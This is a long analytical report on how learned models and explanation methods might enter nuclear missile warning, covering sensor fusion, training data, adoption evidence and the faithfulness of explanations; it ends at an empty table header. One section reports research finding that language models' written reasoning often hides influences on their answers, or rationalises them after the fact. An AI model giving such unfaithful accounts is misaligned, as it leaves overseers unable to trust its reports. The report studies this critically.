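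### Rejecting clutter and typing the missile

Most of the bright points in a satellite's infrared images are not missiles. A learned filter would give each point a score, and the officer would never see any point that scored below a cutoff.

If a learned filter discards a real launch, officers have no alert to question. Strategic Command already accepts that any detection setting trades missed launches against false reports. The main argument for a learned filter is that a good one could reduce both errors at once. Hays writes that developers are exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight.

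The older checks still work fairly well with the model in this position. The radar stays separate, and an officer whose console shows the images can look for a plume. But it is harder to know how the system fails. Petrov distrusted his computer partly because he had spent weeks debugging it. A learned filter has no written rules to debug, and it may make different mistakes after each retraining.

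Once a heat source counts as a missile, a typing model would label what kind it is, for example a short-range missile, an intercontinental one or a rocket carrying a satellite. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) describes a three-level plan for AI that Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, published in March 2026. The plan's most specialised level includes tools "that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats". Edwards gives these tools as an example of a category, which doesn't show that any squadron uses one.

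Agreement between two sensors gives little protection against misidentifying an object. A satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a climbing rocket while its label is wrong. The Russian crews who reportedly mistook a research rocket for a missile in 1995 were tracking a real object. A better check is to calculate the landing point from radar measurements, which takes no learned model because a ballistic warhead coasts after the engines burn out. Hypersonic weapons weaken this check. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article for Space Systems Command, that they look dimmer on radar and that some can manoeuvre, which makes their landing point hard to predict.

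### Fusing the satellite and the radar

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture or score. In late fusion, separate programs turn the satellite data and the radar data into two reports, which a person or another program then compares. In early fusion, one model takes in both streams and gives a single answer. The rule of dual phenomenology assumes something like late fusion.

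Early fusion can help find dim missiles. Such a missile may leave a faint trace in the infrared images and a faint echo on the radar, each too weak for its own program to report. A model with access to both can detect that they match in place and time. This becomes more valuable as missiles get dimmer.

Using a single model to process data from two sensors also removes the reason for trusting their agreement. When two sensors report separately, their agreement is convincing because a fault in one, or light that misleads it, shouldn't affect the other. If a single model processes both and its fitted parameters are wrong for some input, there is no second report to contradict it. Engineers call this a common-cause error, one fault that makes supposedly independent checks wrong together.

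A learned model can make the radar warning depend on the satellite warning even when nothing is broken. Suppose the training data contain thousands of cases in which the satellite detected a launch and a radar track followed. The model will probably give a weak radar echo more weight when the satellite has already reported something, because such echoes were usually missiles in the training data. This makes the model more accurate on most days, but when sunlight causes a false satellite detection, the model may count a meaningless echo as a missile, and the radar will seem to confirm the error.

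A single score also hides what each sensor contributed. For example, a simple fusion program might give each sensor points for or against an attack and show the officer only the total. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Satellite | Radar | Score on the screen | What two separate reports would tell the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4 | Both sensors have detected missiles |
| +4 | 0 | 4 | The satellite has detected missiles; the radar doesn't cover that area |
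| +6 | −2 | 4 | The satellite is very sure; the radar covers the area and has found nothing |

Only the top row satisfies dual phenomenology. With separate reports, an officer would pass the top case up the chain, wait for radar in the middle one, and suspect a satellite fault in the bottom one. With the score alone, the officer has no reason to treat them differently. In this toy program, an engineer could fix this by displaying the two numbers that make up the total. A learned model may have no such numbers to display, because the effect of a radar echo on its score can depend on the satellite data.

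The rule requiring two agreeing reports exists for the rare occasion when one source is wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Supporters of early fusion could answer that the rule throws information away, because a well-trained score already allows for missing or contrary radar data. They are probably right on average, but a score fitted to data from working sensors was trained on no examples of such a failure.

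Fusion therefore matters more than the other four positions, because a fusion model can remove the separate sensor reports that people would use to catch a mistake. Separate reports of that kind exposed NORAD's faulty machine in June 1980. Radar can later expose a mistake by a filter or a typing model, and someone who goes back to the sensor reports can set aside a poor estimate of intent or a misleading summary.

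Official plans point towards combining satellite and radar data. The Space Force is replacing the ground system that processes its infrared data with FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders quotes Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior manager of the programme, as saying that FORGE will process all the data centrally and that operators could correlate a satellite detection with ground radar data. Another manager says that FORGE will in future take in data from the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, which track long-range missiles. Neither manager mentions a learned model, and an ordinary rule can match two detections by time and position. Even without a learned model, a fault in shared software could affect both kinds of evidence. Sodders does not say whether the radars will also keep a separate line to the command centres.

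The satellites and radars already share a chain of command. Colonel Bobby Schmitt's unit, Mission Delta 4, delivers warning from three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats*. The sensors are still physically independent, but the shared command means that software and procedures are what keep their reports separate.

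In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for something much closer to early fusion. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) describes the requested software, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would combine radar feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" for people or automated systems. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. This is only an announced request, and the article describes a tool for space and missile threats in general, without mentioning the formal attack assessment.

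A five-second delay would leave the warning officer nearly all of the three minutes in Blair's timeline. But the office also specifies a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, or 60 to 90 megabytes over three minutes. No officer could read that much, so the remaining time would help only if the screen showed which parts to check.

### Inferring intent and writing the summary

Intent models would start running earlier than the others, hours or days before a launch. They would use many indicators, such as troop movements and radio traffic, to estimate whether an adversary is preparing to attack. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst can spot them. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that finds "predictive threat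 behaviors" beyond the reach of human analysis.

Advance notice would be useful, since hours allow far more questioning than minutes, but no sensor can measure intent. Engineers can label a recording "launch" because a rocket took off, whereas the label "preparing to attack" is usually an analyst's opinion, perhaps formed years later. Analysts would also struggle to confirm any pattern that only the software could find.

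A high estimate of hostile intent would also affect how people interpret sensor data. Commanders weigh a warning against the political situation, as officers did in 1979. With an intent model, software would supply part of that context. If the model also takes in data from the warning satellites, a false launch detection could raise the estimate of intent, which would then make the launch seem more believable. Hays worries that automated pattern recognition could flag ambiguous signals and set off premature alerts.

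In the last position, a language model summarizes the whole picture for a commander in a few sentences. People already know this use of AI, and it might save time in a conference call with a dozen people. Hays lists language processing among the tools that could reduce delay and error when information passes between machines and people. According to Edwards, the Space Force's plan includes general-purpose AI tools for staff across the department, but that is not evidence that anyone uses them in missile warning.

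A short summary can leave out the details that reveal a fault. In June 1980 the clearest sign of one was that different command posts had different numbers on their screens. A model asked for one clear paragraph might have picked one number, or written that several sites reported missiles, which would have been true but badly misleading. Contractors advertise this kind of simplification as a benefit. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) claims that AI combines data from several sensors and "simplifies what operators see". Whether an officer would want that depends on what the AI removes. Hays rates automated sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it can change how leaders see a situation and bias their decisions.

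The officer at the console could compare the summary with the displays, although that would take some of the three minutes. A commander on the phone has no displays to check and may not know which words came from a person.

### No recorded attack to learn from

Engineers have a good supply of missile recordings for teaching a model to reject clutter and identify missile types. Judging by how many launches the crews at Buckley see, the archive must grow by thousands a year even in quiet times. However, all the recordings are of tests, space launches or conventional strikes. No country has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so the archive has no example of the event that strategic warning exists to detect.

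Simulation can only partly fill the gap. Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens* reports that a Space Force laboratory adapting AI for battle management starts by training systems on synthetic data and checking whether the models deliver the predicted results. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but people wrote both the data and the predictions, so a model that passes has matched its designers' idea of an attack. The designers also have to guess how satellite and radar reports would line up in an attack, and a fusion model trained on the simulated data will learn that guess.

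In a real attack, a learned model would therefore have to extrapolate from tests and small wars to something much larger. There might be hundreds of missiles within minutes, along with jamming and strikes on the satellites. The attacker would also try to avoid detection and could choose a pattern that no test had included. Hays adds that an adversary could tamper with the training data beforehand.

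The recordings also come from sensors that the Space Force is replacing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the service has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites. The next generation will include many satellites in low and medium orbits, much closer to the Earth. A plume will look different from there, so engineers will have to convert old recordings, simulate new ones, or wait until the new satellites have recorded enough launches.

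Officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, and they also train on simulations, but they can reason about causes. Petrov had no example of a real first strike to compare with his screen, but he could ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A model that classifies infrared images can only compare a new image with patterns in the images it was trained on.

Forden and colleagues think sunlight on high clouds caused the false alarm of 1983. Suppose engineers had trained a model on everything the Soviet satellites had recorded up to that night. The satellites were new, and the alignment of sun, cloud and sensor was unusual, so the recordings would probably have held no similar case labelled as sunlight. If the model had to choose between "launch" and "not a launch", it would probably have given the same wrong answer as the real computer, because a sudden bright source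 over an American missile field resembles a launch much more than it resembles steady glare.

Engineers call such a case an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data the model was trained on. The weakness is not unique to learned models, since the rule-based software of 1983 failed on the same case. A learned filter trained on enough recordings of glints might well do better than the old rules, but that training would fix only this case and perhaps others close to it. Engineers still wouldn't know which other unrecorded combinations of light, weather and orbit would cause the model to fail.

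### What is public about adoption

Officials have said more about their plans for machine learning than about what they have installed. In his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, Cotton said that Strategic Command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. He also described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture, and said the command needed more data scientists. These statements suggest that adoption was mostly still ahead in early 2025. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" suggests that this promise covers warning as well as launch orders.

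Correll made similar remarks in August 2026. GovCIO Media reports that he wants to fuse space-based sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better, and that he said AI would not replace people in key decisions. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" on integrating and deploying new technology.

Congress has set a loose limit on AI. As Hays quotes it, the defence authorisation act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise the integrity of three nuclear safeguards: the functionality of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the need for human action to carry out a presidential decision. These do not include sensor data or attack assessment.

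The best-documented change is in FORGE. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new FORGE data-processing software for operational use on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command said in its own release about the acceptance that the software provides improved sensor processing and faster threat detection, and did not mention AI.

SciTec, the company that wrote the software, claims that it includes "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every level, and that this is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system". The company's president made the same claim in a sponsored post at Breaking Defense, but said he couldn't go into detail. The claim may well be true, but SciTec is selling the product, and "AI/ML" can also mean statistical methods that are decades old. If the software does use a learned model, that model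 is already helping a warning squadron sort infrared signals. Mishra and Reiner could still be right about rule-based software, since their paper appeared in the same month that the squadron accepted the new system.

The Space Force seems to be starting with theatre warning. SciTec's president expected theatre operations in 2024 and strategic operations in 2026. Both dates have slipped, if the September 2025 acceptance was the theatre step. Sodders writes that FORGE will support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission she calls "no-fail", by early 2027. DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* reports that the squadron already has the underlying hardware and operating system. So when the software moves to strategic warning, its record will come from a mission that tolerates false reports, which matter far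 more in strategic warning.

Updates will also come much faster. DefenseScoop reports that the Space Force plans to upgrade FORGE at least once a year, while SciTec's president says the last major upgrade to missile warning software took 15 years. Frequent updates let engineers fix faults quickly, but they also give officers less time to learn how any one version tends to fail.

Beyond this, the evidence is inference. Saltini and colleagues write that "we can assume" strategic warning will use AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, and they think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let government nuclear laboratories test their language models. That shows official interest, but testing a language model in a laboratory is very different from using one in missile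 warning. NORAD's Pathfinder programme is closer to that use. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, which has helped operators assess threats faster, but this shared picture is not a formal attack assessment.

Hays is more cautious, and writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. It isn't clear whether a filter in the ground system would count as one of those points. If it doesn't, a learned model could reach the strategic warning squadron in a routine software update, without such a decision.

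## What explanation methods compute and whether their output can be trusted

An officer on the watch floor cannot trace a learned model's alert back to a written rule. Engineers can instead offer an explanation method, a procedure that produces a reason, picture or example meant to show why a model gave an output. Most of these methods work on a finished model without changing it. The methods, running times and test results described below come from civilian research on photographs, medical scans and survey satellites, and a missile-warning model might behave differently.

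An explanation helps during a warning only if the officer can get it and read it within the three minutes that Blair's timeline allows for checking and reporting. It also needs faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed. A quick, clear explanation with low faithfulness can do harm by giving the officer a false reason to believe the alert.

Different explanation methods are used to answer different questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 studies, lists the usual ones, including why, why not, what if and how to. These are all questions about the system, but the officer's main question is whether there is a missile.

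### A sunlit cloud scored as a launch

One invented example can test every method. A warning satellite records a 224-by-224-pixel infrared frame of a missile field. A high cloud reflects sunlight into the sensor, as Forden and colleagues think happened in 1983, and a bright spot appears within seconds. A learned model gives the frame a launch score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 raises an alarm. How far to trust such a score is a separate problem. The model's training recordings included no reflection like this one. An officer sees the alarm and asks for an explanation.

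### Heat maps from gradients

Most image models are neural networks, which pass a frame through a stack of layers, each a set of numbers calculated from the layer before. A gradient is the rate at which the final score would change if one of those numbers rose slightly. A program can calculate the gradients for every pixel in one backward run through the network, so heat maps built from gradients are quick to produce.

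The best-known method, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the last layer that still has the layout of an image. That layer holds many small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some learned pattern. The program then takes four steps:

1. It calculates the gradient of the launch score for every cell of every feature map.
2. It averages the gradients within each map, which gives that map one weight.
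3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together.
4. It sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the frame as a coloured overlay.

In symbols, with $F$ for the launch score, $A^k$ for the k-th feature map and $Z$ for the number of cells in a map:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

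In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed thirteen explanation methods on eight image models. Grad-CAM averaged 26.5 milliseconds per image. Its output is coarse, often a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell covers a block 32 pixels wide on the example frame, while a distant plume may fill only a few pixels.

If the method works correctly, the heat map for the example frame highlights the cell that contains the cloud, which is where the score came from. The officer can then rule out a few faults, such as the model reacting to a dead pixel or to the edge of the frame. But a real launch from a silo under that cloud would produce almost the same map. The model's mistake was to classify reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust, and the map can't show this because it contains only locations.

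Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gives every pixel its own value. The method starts from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, which for images can be a black frame. The program changes the baseline step by step into the real frame, calculates each pixel's gradient along the way and adds the results up:

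$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the real frame and $x'_i$ its brightness in the baseline. The values the method assigns to the pixels always sum to the difference between the two frames' scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) lists this among the method's guarantees. If the black frame scores 0.02 and the cloud frame 0.90, the method divides exactly 0.88 among the pixels. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 percent of that difference. Nishankar and colleagues timed this at about half a second.

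The guarantee covers the total, but how the method divides that total among the pixels depends on the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that the formula gives more weight to values far from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore tend to get more credit, and black pixels get exactly zero, even if the model relied on the dark sky around the spot. The cloud is the brightest thing in the frame, so it would get most of the credit almost regardless of the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images of land cover, adds that choosing a sensible baseline is harder when the sensor records several spectral bands.

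An engineer could exploit this weakness by choosing a typical sunlit cloud as the baseline. The map would then show what makes this frame look more like a launch than a reflection does, which is close to what the officer wants to know. But this requires correctly labeled recordings of sunlit clouds, and a team that had them could have trained the model on them in the first place.

A heat map may not even highlight the right pixels. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map's weight fell on the object in a photograph. A random map would put 18 percent of its weight there, and no method averaged more than 60 percent on any of the eight models. On one recent type of network, Grad-CAM reached only 27 percent, and its maps scattered into the corners and the background. If a heat map highlighted empty ocean, the officer couldn't tell whether the warning model was wrong or only the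 map.

### Scores for patches and features

Other methods treat the model as a sealed box and learn about it by changing the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Applied to the example frame, it would go as follows. The program cuts the frame into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the frame with random patches greyed out and runs the warning model on every copy. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, so that each patch gets a number for how much its presence raises the score. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

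$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the frame $x$, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations.

LIME's extra runs take time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each image in 2016. The 2026 benchmark gives 1.5 seconds, but *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports 50.5 seconds for a mammogram, against 0.29 for Grad-CAM. The random copies also make the explanation unstable. The mammogram study ran LIME five times on the same image and found substantial differences, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty to the sampling itself. In June 1980, disagreement between displays was a sign of a fault, but two command posts that ran LIME separately on the same frame could get different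 explanations when nothing was wrong, unless engineers made both sites use the same random numbers.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can't explain why a model labels a photograph "retro" if the reason is its sepia tint, because the tint covers the whole image and no single patch is responsible. Similarly, LIME would give the bright patch in the cloud frame a high weight, but no patch represents the cause of the error, which is the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

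LIME is more useful to engineers who have weeks to spend. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly sorted 94 percent of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Engineers could look for this kind of fault in a missile filter before installing it, for example by checking whether it recognises launches by the position of a known test range.

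SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, puts the division of credit on a firmer footing. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features of the input are the players and the model's score is the payout. The method records how much the score rises when a feature joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average:

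$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a combination of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's score when it receives only the features in $S$. Suppose the warning model used only three features of the bright spot: its brightness, its sudden onset, and its location over a missile field. The numbers in this example are invented.

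| Features the model receives | Launch score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.30 |
| Onset | 0.20 |
| Location | 0.10 |
| Brightness and onset | 0.80 |
| Brightness and location | 0.40 |
| Onset and location | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Brightness adds 0.20 on its own, 0.60 when onset is already included, 0.30 when location is, and 0.70 when both are. The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so brightness gets a credit of 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.30 to onset and 0.05 to location. These three credits and the starting score of 0.10 add up to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions, this is the only division with three reasonable properties. One is consistency, which means that a feature's credit can't fall if the model changes to rely on it more.

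The officer now knows that the alarm came mostly from a bright source that appeared suddenly, which describes the cloud but would also describe a rocket. A list of named features has one advantage over a heat map, because an officer can notice what is missing from it. But only an officer who already suspects reflected sunlight would notice that the sun's position played no part in the score, which is a concrete reason to doubt it.

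The exact calculation takes eight runs of the model for three features, and each extra feature doubles the number. If the features were the 49 cells of a Grad-CAM grid, it would take about 563 trillion runs, or some 18,000 years at a millisecond each. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the calculation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to do it in general.

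Software therefore approximates Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, samples some combinations of features and fits a weighted sum to them. It usually assumes that the features vary independently, so it may pair a sudden bright source with a sun position that could never produce it. In tests reported in *FastSHAP* (2021), Kernel SHAP took about 65 seconds per photograph. FastSHAP took about two milliseconds because it uses a separate network, trained for more than two hours, to produce the values directly. An officer using FastSHAP would rely on a second learned model to explain the first, and an unfamiliar reflection could mislead both.

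### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. For the example frame, the program searches for the nearest altered frame $x'$ that would not raise an alarm:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') < 0.5$$

The function $d$ measures how far the altered frame is from the real one. Each step of the search requires roughly one gradient calculation, about 32 milliseconds in the 2026 timings, so a hundred steps would take around three seconds. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) takes another approach, first using Shapley values to sort the factors for and against a classification.

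A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have prevented the alarm. For a cloud mistaken for a launch, it might be "no alarm if the source were 30 percent dimmer". This doesn't help much, because many real launches would also drop below the threshold if they were 30 percent dimmer. Without limits on what may change, the method could also return a faint speckle across the frame that no person could see or interpret. Engineers can restrict it to physically meaningful changes, such as "no alarm if the source had stayed still for 20 seconds". An officer could check that against the sensor data, but the method can only give this explanation if the model uses movement.

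Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that explanations of this type can generally show why the machine did not give another answer, but not why that answer might be right. The officer needs the evidence for the other answer, which here is sunlight.

A program can also search the archive and show the past recordings most like the new one. It compares the numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for the new recording with those it produces for each archived recording. With 100,000 recordings and 2,000 numbers each, the comparison takes 200 million multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second. Officers might find this the most natural explanation, since they also compare an alert with what they have seen before.

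Showing the officer similar recordings would probably make things worse in the case of the cloud reflection. The archive holds no reflection like this one, so the officer would see the false plume next to four plumes from real launches. The measure of similarity also comes from the model that made the mistake. A well-designed console would show how distant the nearest match is, because a large distance suggests an out-of-distribution input.

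### Whether heat maps depend on the model

The worst failure of a heat map is to look convincing while having little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two simple tests for this ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map).

The first test replaced the network's fitted numbers with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once. This destroys everything the network learned, so the heat map should change completely. The second test trained the same network on data with shuffled labels, which leaves nothing real to learn, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Both tests used standard statistics, such as the correlation between pixel rankings, to measure how similar the maps were.

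*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. The maps still looked good because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes, people expect the outline of an object to matter, so even a program that only traces edges produces a picture that seems to make sense. On an infrared frame, an edge tracer would outline the sunlit cloud whatever the model had computed.

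Later work softened the verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed in its experiments, which used images with several objects where the researchers knew beforehand which object decided the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond when the network's weights are randomized. So plain gradients and integrated gradients look safer than the guided versions. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and a map could pass while omitting half of what produced the score.

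Researchers have tried to grade faithfulness more finely by hiding the pixels that a map marks as important and measuring how far the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, hiding the pixels it ranks highest should lower the score most. Nishankar and colleagues applied a standard version of this test, called faithfulness correlation, to all thirteen methods. The methods' average results ran from −0.072 to 0.085, where 1 is perfect, and results varied so much from image to image that the test couldn't separate good methods from bad ones. The team limits this conclusion to the standard settings, but engineers who used those settings to choose a method for a warning console would be picking more or less at random.

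*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* explains one reason why grading an explanation map by hiding pixels can fail on satellite scenes. If farmland covers most of an image, hiding some of it barely changes the model's score, so even a faithful map gets a poor grade. A single bright spot on a dark background is easier to test because hiding it would remove the signal, but reflections scattered along a bank of cloud would cause the same problem as farmland. Hiding pixels also creates frames unlike any the sensor would record, and the model's response to them may be meaningless.

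Even with better tests, an explanation would not identify the cloud. A perfectly faithful explanation of the example would be "this spot is bright and appeared suddenly", because that is what the model responded to. Faithfulness protects the officer from a false account of the model, but the officer still has to recognise that the model's reason is a bad one.

### Explanations written by a language model

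A language model could write a plain-English explanation of every alert, which would be easier to follow than a coloured overlay. But the language model did not calculate the image model's score of 0.90. Unless engineers give it access to the warning model's workings, it can only describe the score and perhaps the heat map, and its explanation can be no more faithful than that material. It might well write that the source "shows the rapid brightening typical of a boosting missile", which repeats the mistake in expert language.

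When the language model makes the judgement itself, for example by estimating an adversary's intent from intelligence reports, it can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they combined. The paper argues that a chain of thought often fails this standard while looking persuasive.

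In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours another option. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports earlier tests of this kind on two reasoning models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

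Young repeated the experiment on twelve publicly downloadable reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so the newer results are better than the earlier ones but very uneven. Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5 percent of the models' long working notes acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of their short final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, though a short answer also has less room for it. Either way, a commander who receives only the final answer is less likely to learn what influenced the result.

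These percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to the test itself, arguing that a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because no text lists every influence on an answer and leaving one out does not make the stated steps false. That is a fair defence of a student's exam answer, but in a warning the omitted influence could be what the officer most needs to know. If an intelligence report about rising tension moved a model from "probably sunlight" to "probably a launch", and the text discussed only the plume, the officer would believe that the infrared evidence had determined the answer.

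*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that had hidden biases and justified their answers afterwards, even on ordinary questions without planted hints. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model produced a plausible chain of reasoning to fit an answer it had been given. The written reasoning did not reveal this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

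*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the role of the text depends on how difficult the task is. These findings probably help least with missile warning. A model can recognize whether a bright spot is a launch in a single step, without writing anything down, so text about that decision would mostly play no part in reaching it. Estimating intent from dozens of reports is more like the hard problems, so the model's written steps might deserve more trust there.

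*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to detect unfaithful text from a model's internal states, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning move through the network's layers in different ways. If this works reliably, engineers could use it to screen a language model before deployment. On the watch floor, it would give the officer another score from a method they can't inspect.

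### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly, and that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision requires an opaque model, and that most people who build opaque models never try an interpretable one.

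A readable warning model could be a scorecard. In this invented one, an alarm needs at least 4 points:

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| The source brightens within ten seconds | +3 |
| It stays bright for more than a minute | +2 |
| It moves along a rising path | +3 |
| Sun, cloud and satellite line up for a reflection | −4 |

A sunlit cloud that lasts more than a minute scores 1 and raises no alarm. A real launch scores 8, or 4 if it happens during such an alignment, which is just enough to raise one. The scorecard is the model's whole calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. It can still be wrong. If engineers had left out the last line, the cloud would score 5 and the officer would get a false alarm, as Petrov did. But a physicist reading the scorecard in peacetime could notice that it didn't account for the sun, which nobody could do by reading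 millions of fitted numbers.

The reply to Rudin is that opaque models may be more accurate. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets, which creates a tension with readability. The tension is worse with raw sensor data, because one pixel in an infrared frame means nothing by itself and a readable model needs somebody to define the observations first, such as "rising path". A dim missile against a bright background may leave only a faint pattern that no one has named, and an opaque network might detect it where the scorecard can't. Rudin's paper uses a computer vision example to show that readable models can work on images, but neither side has tested infrared warning data. If the opaque model missed fewer real launches, a commander would have a strong reason to prefer it, so Rudin's argument depends on a comparison that someone with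 access to the recordings would have to run.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes two compromises. In model distillation, engineers train a simple, readable model to imitate the opaque one. The copy explains the original only where the two agree, and they are likely to differ on a frame unlike the training data. Intrinsic methods use networks designed to produce an explanation along with the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* presents an image model of this kind that engineers can read patch by patch. Its maps changed greatly when its developers randomised its parameters, as a faithful explanation's maps should. Another such design, the B-cos network, took about one second per image in *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023), a study of cracks in materials. These networks reduce the doubt about faithfulness, but they show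 only which patch mattered, so their maps of the sunlit cloud would look like maps of a launch.

A hybrid looks more promising. An opaque network could find faint sources, and a readable scorecard could decide which to report, with separate lines for movement, sun angle and radar. The network could still miss a missile, but an officer could check each reason for an alarm.

### Computing time and reading time

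The table gives the time each method needs for a single alert. Three of the computing times are estimates, and the rest come from the studies above. All the reading times are estimates that assume 240 words a minute for text and five seconds for a picture. They don't include time to think about what the explanation means.

| Method | Computing time | Reading time | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
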